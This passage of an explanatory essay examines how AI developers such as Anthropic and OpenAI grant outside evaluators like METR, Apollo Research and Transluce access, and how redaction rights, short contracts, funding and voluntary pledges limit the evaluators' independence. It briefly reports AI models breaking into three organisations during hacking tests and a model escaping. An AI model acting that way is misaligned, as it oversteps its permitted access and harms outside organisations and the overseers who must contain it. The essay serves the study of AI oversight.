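By mid-October Anthropic had accepted that it could not veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. How useful this arrangement is to readers depends on what is left after redaction. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, Anthropic made five redactions, and METR thought the redacted passages would not have told the public much more about the risk.

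The next major test went less well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster, which is plausible because the assessment was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. But the redactions mean readers have to take more of the argument on trust.

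The same problem arose in August, when OpenAI had the right to redact the Hugging Face investigation. In their report, which Redwood Research published, the investigators wrote that they believed it lacked important information and that they and OpenAI could not agree on how to describe what was missing. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a summary of Reuters' reporting, they also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said their main conclusions had not changed. An evaluator that hopes to work with a developer again may accept such suggestions more readily.

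### Who pays, and who can end the arrangement

Neither company appears to have said publicly who pays for the new assessments. Under OpenAI's earlier terms, according to Stan Ventures, outside assessors received money or subsidised computing whether or not their results were favourable. But an evaluator on a fixed fee still has a reason to avoid upsetting the client, because it could lose the next contract if its report is unfavourable.

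Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes closer to this than most evaluators could, because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It could probably survive if one developer stopped cooperating, but it would lose the access that makes its work valuable. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks its present role looks much like contract work.

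OpenAI's protocols cover dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, but a developer can still stop working with an evaluator by letting its agreement expire. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI lasts six weeks and Apollo Research's lasts four months. METR's first agreement to examine Anthropic's break-ins lasts eight weeks, though METR has wider access at Anthropic separately. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment with broader access in early 2027, but either could easily drop the plan.

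A developer could also keep the evaluators but end their right to publish. It would still get useful feedback, such as learning of a gap in its monitoring, without the legal and public consequences. Goodfire's arrangement is already close to this. Private feedback makes models safer, but victims and regulators don't learn about incidents from it.

### The White House Accord and the Frontier Model Forum

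Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its new assessments support that commitment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord may therefore encourage other signatories to give outside evaluators access.

The accord gives no clear instructions for conducting the reviews, according to RBC-Ukraine. A developer could arguably keep its pledge by choosing a friendly auditor, asking one narrow question and ending the contract after a week. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for full independence, broad access and protection from retaliation by the companies. Each of these would make the pledge harder to keep with a token review.

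Developers also have their own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A developer can therefore warn other members how a model escaped without telling the public. But unlike the nuclear institute, the Forum does not inspect or grade its members, and outsiders can't see how often members warn one another. Anthropic says it began its July search because of OpenAI's public disclosure, which suggests that it had not received a detailed private warning first.

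The Frontier Model Forum also leaves outside assessments largely to each developer's judgement. In its report on the subject, it writes that developers "may engage" assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. One purpose it describes is to check how the developer carried out its own assessments and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. An assessor doing this could find flags that staff had closed without investigating, but only if the developer chose to ask for such a check.

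### When outside tests stop

A developer can have a good reason to suspend outside scrutiny. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic halted external hacking tests of its unreleased models for several weeks after finding that its models had broken into three organisations. The break-ins had happened in a testing partner's faulty environment, so continuing the tests would have risked another.

However, Anthropic paused its own tests of unreleased models only briefly. For part of that time, it could apparently measure how well those models hacked while outside testers could not. Nothing suggests that it meant to avoid scrutiny, but a developer that did could give the same reason. That excuse would be harder to use if developers and testers agreed in advance on what a tester must repair and who decides when the repair is good enough. The developer could also let outsiders watch its own tests in the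 meantime.

### Can voluntary access last?

Supporters of voluntary access can point out that its terms improved quickly. Anthropic went from seeking editorial control to giving up its veto within about ten days, according to Reuters' sources, and no law required it to. Competition for recruits and customers may encourage other developers to follow. Most of the airline programmes that lapsed also returned without a law forcing companies and unions back together.

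It may also be too early to write today's methods into law, because the statute could soon be out of date. The Hugging Face investigators had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong. Companies may also do only the minimum a law requires. Mowshowitz writes on thezvi that Anthropic produced one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept another as its real policy.

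These arguments are strongest for developers that are doing well. Suppose the developer in the worked example fell behind its rivals, and the benefit of being trusted dropped from $50 million a year to $10 million because customers cared more that its models were weaker. Even with a 10% chance of an incident, the evaluator's expected cost of $26 million would exceed the benefit. The developer would also be less able to afford a pause. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause for a similar reason.

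Only a legal duty would bind such a developer or one that never volunteered. Amodei himself argues that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and his November essay proposes making embedded evaluators part of federal law. A law could also settle matters that present agreements leave to the developer, such as who chooses the evaluator and whether the developer can end the arrangement after an unfavourable report.

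The older schemes mostly support the case for a law. Voluntary milk testing reached few farms, and the nuclear institute had the backing of a regulator that could close a plant. The airline programmes are the best evidence against a law, but even their success depended on the FAA, because pilots had little reason to confess unless they faced a penalty that the programme could protect them from.

A law would not make employees talk openly to evaluators or make evaluators competent, so developers and evaluators would still need to work out many of the details together. OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo Research will be an early test. If the four months began in November, they will end around March 2027, and OpenAI will then have to decide whether to invite the team back.
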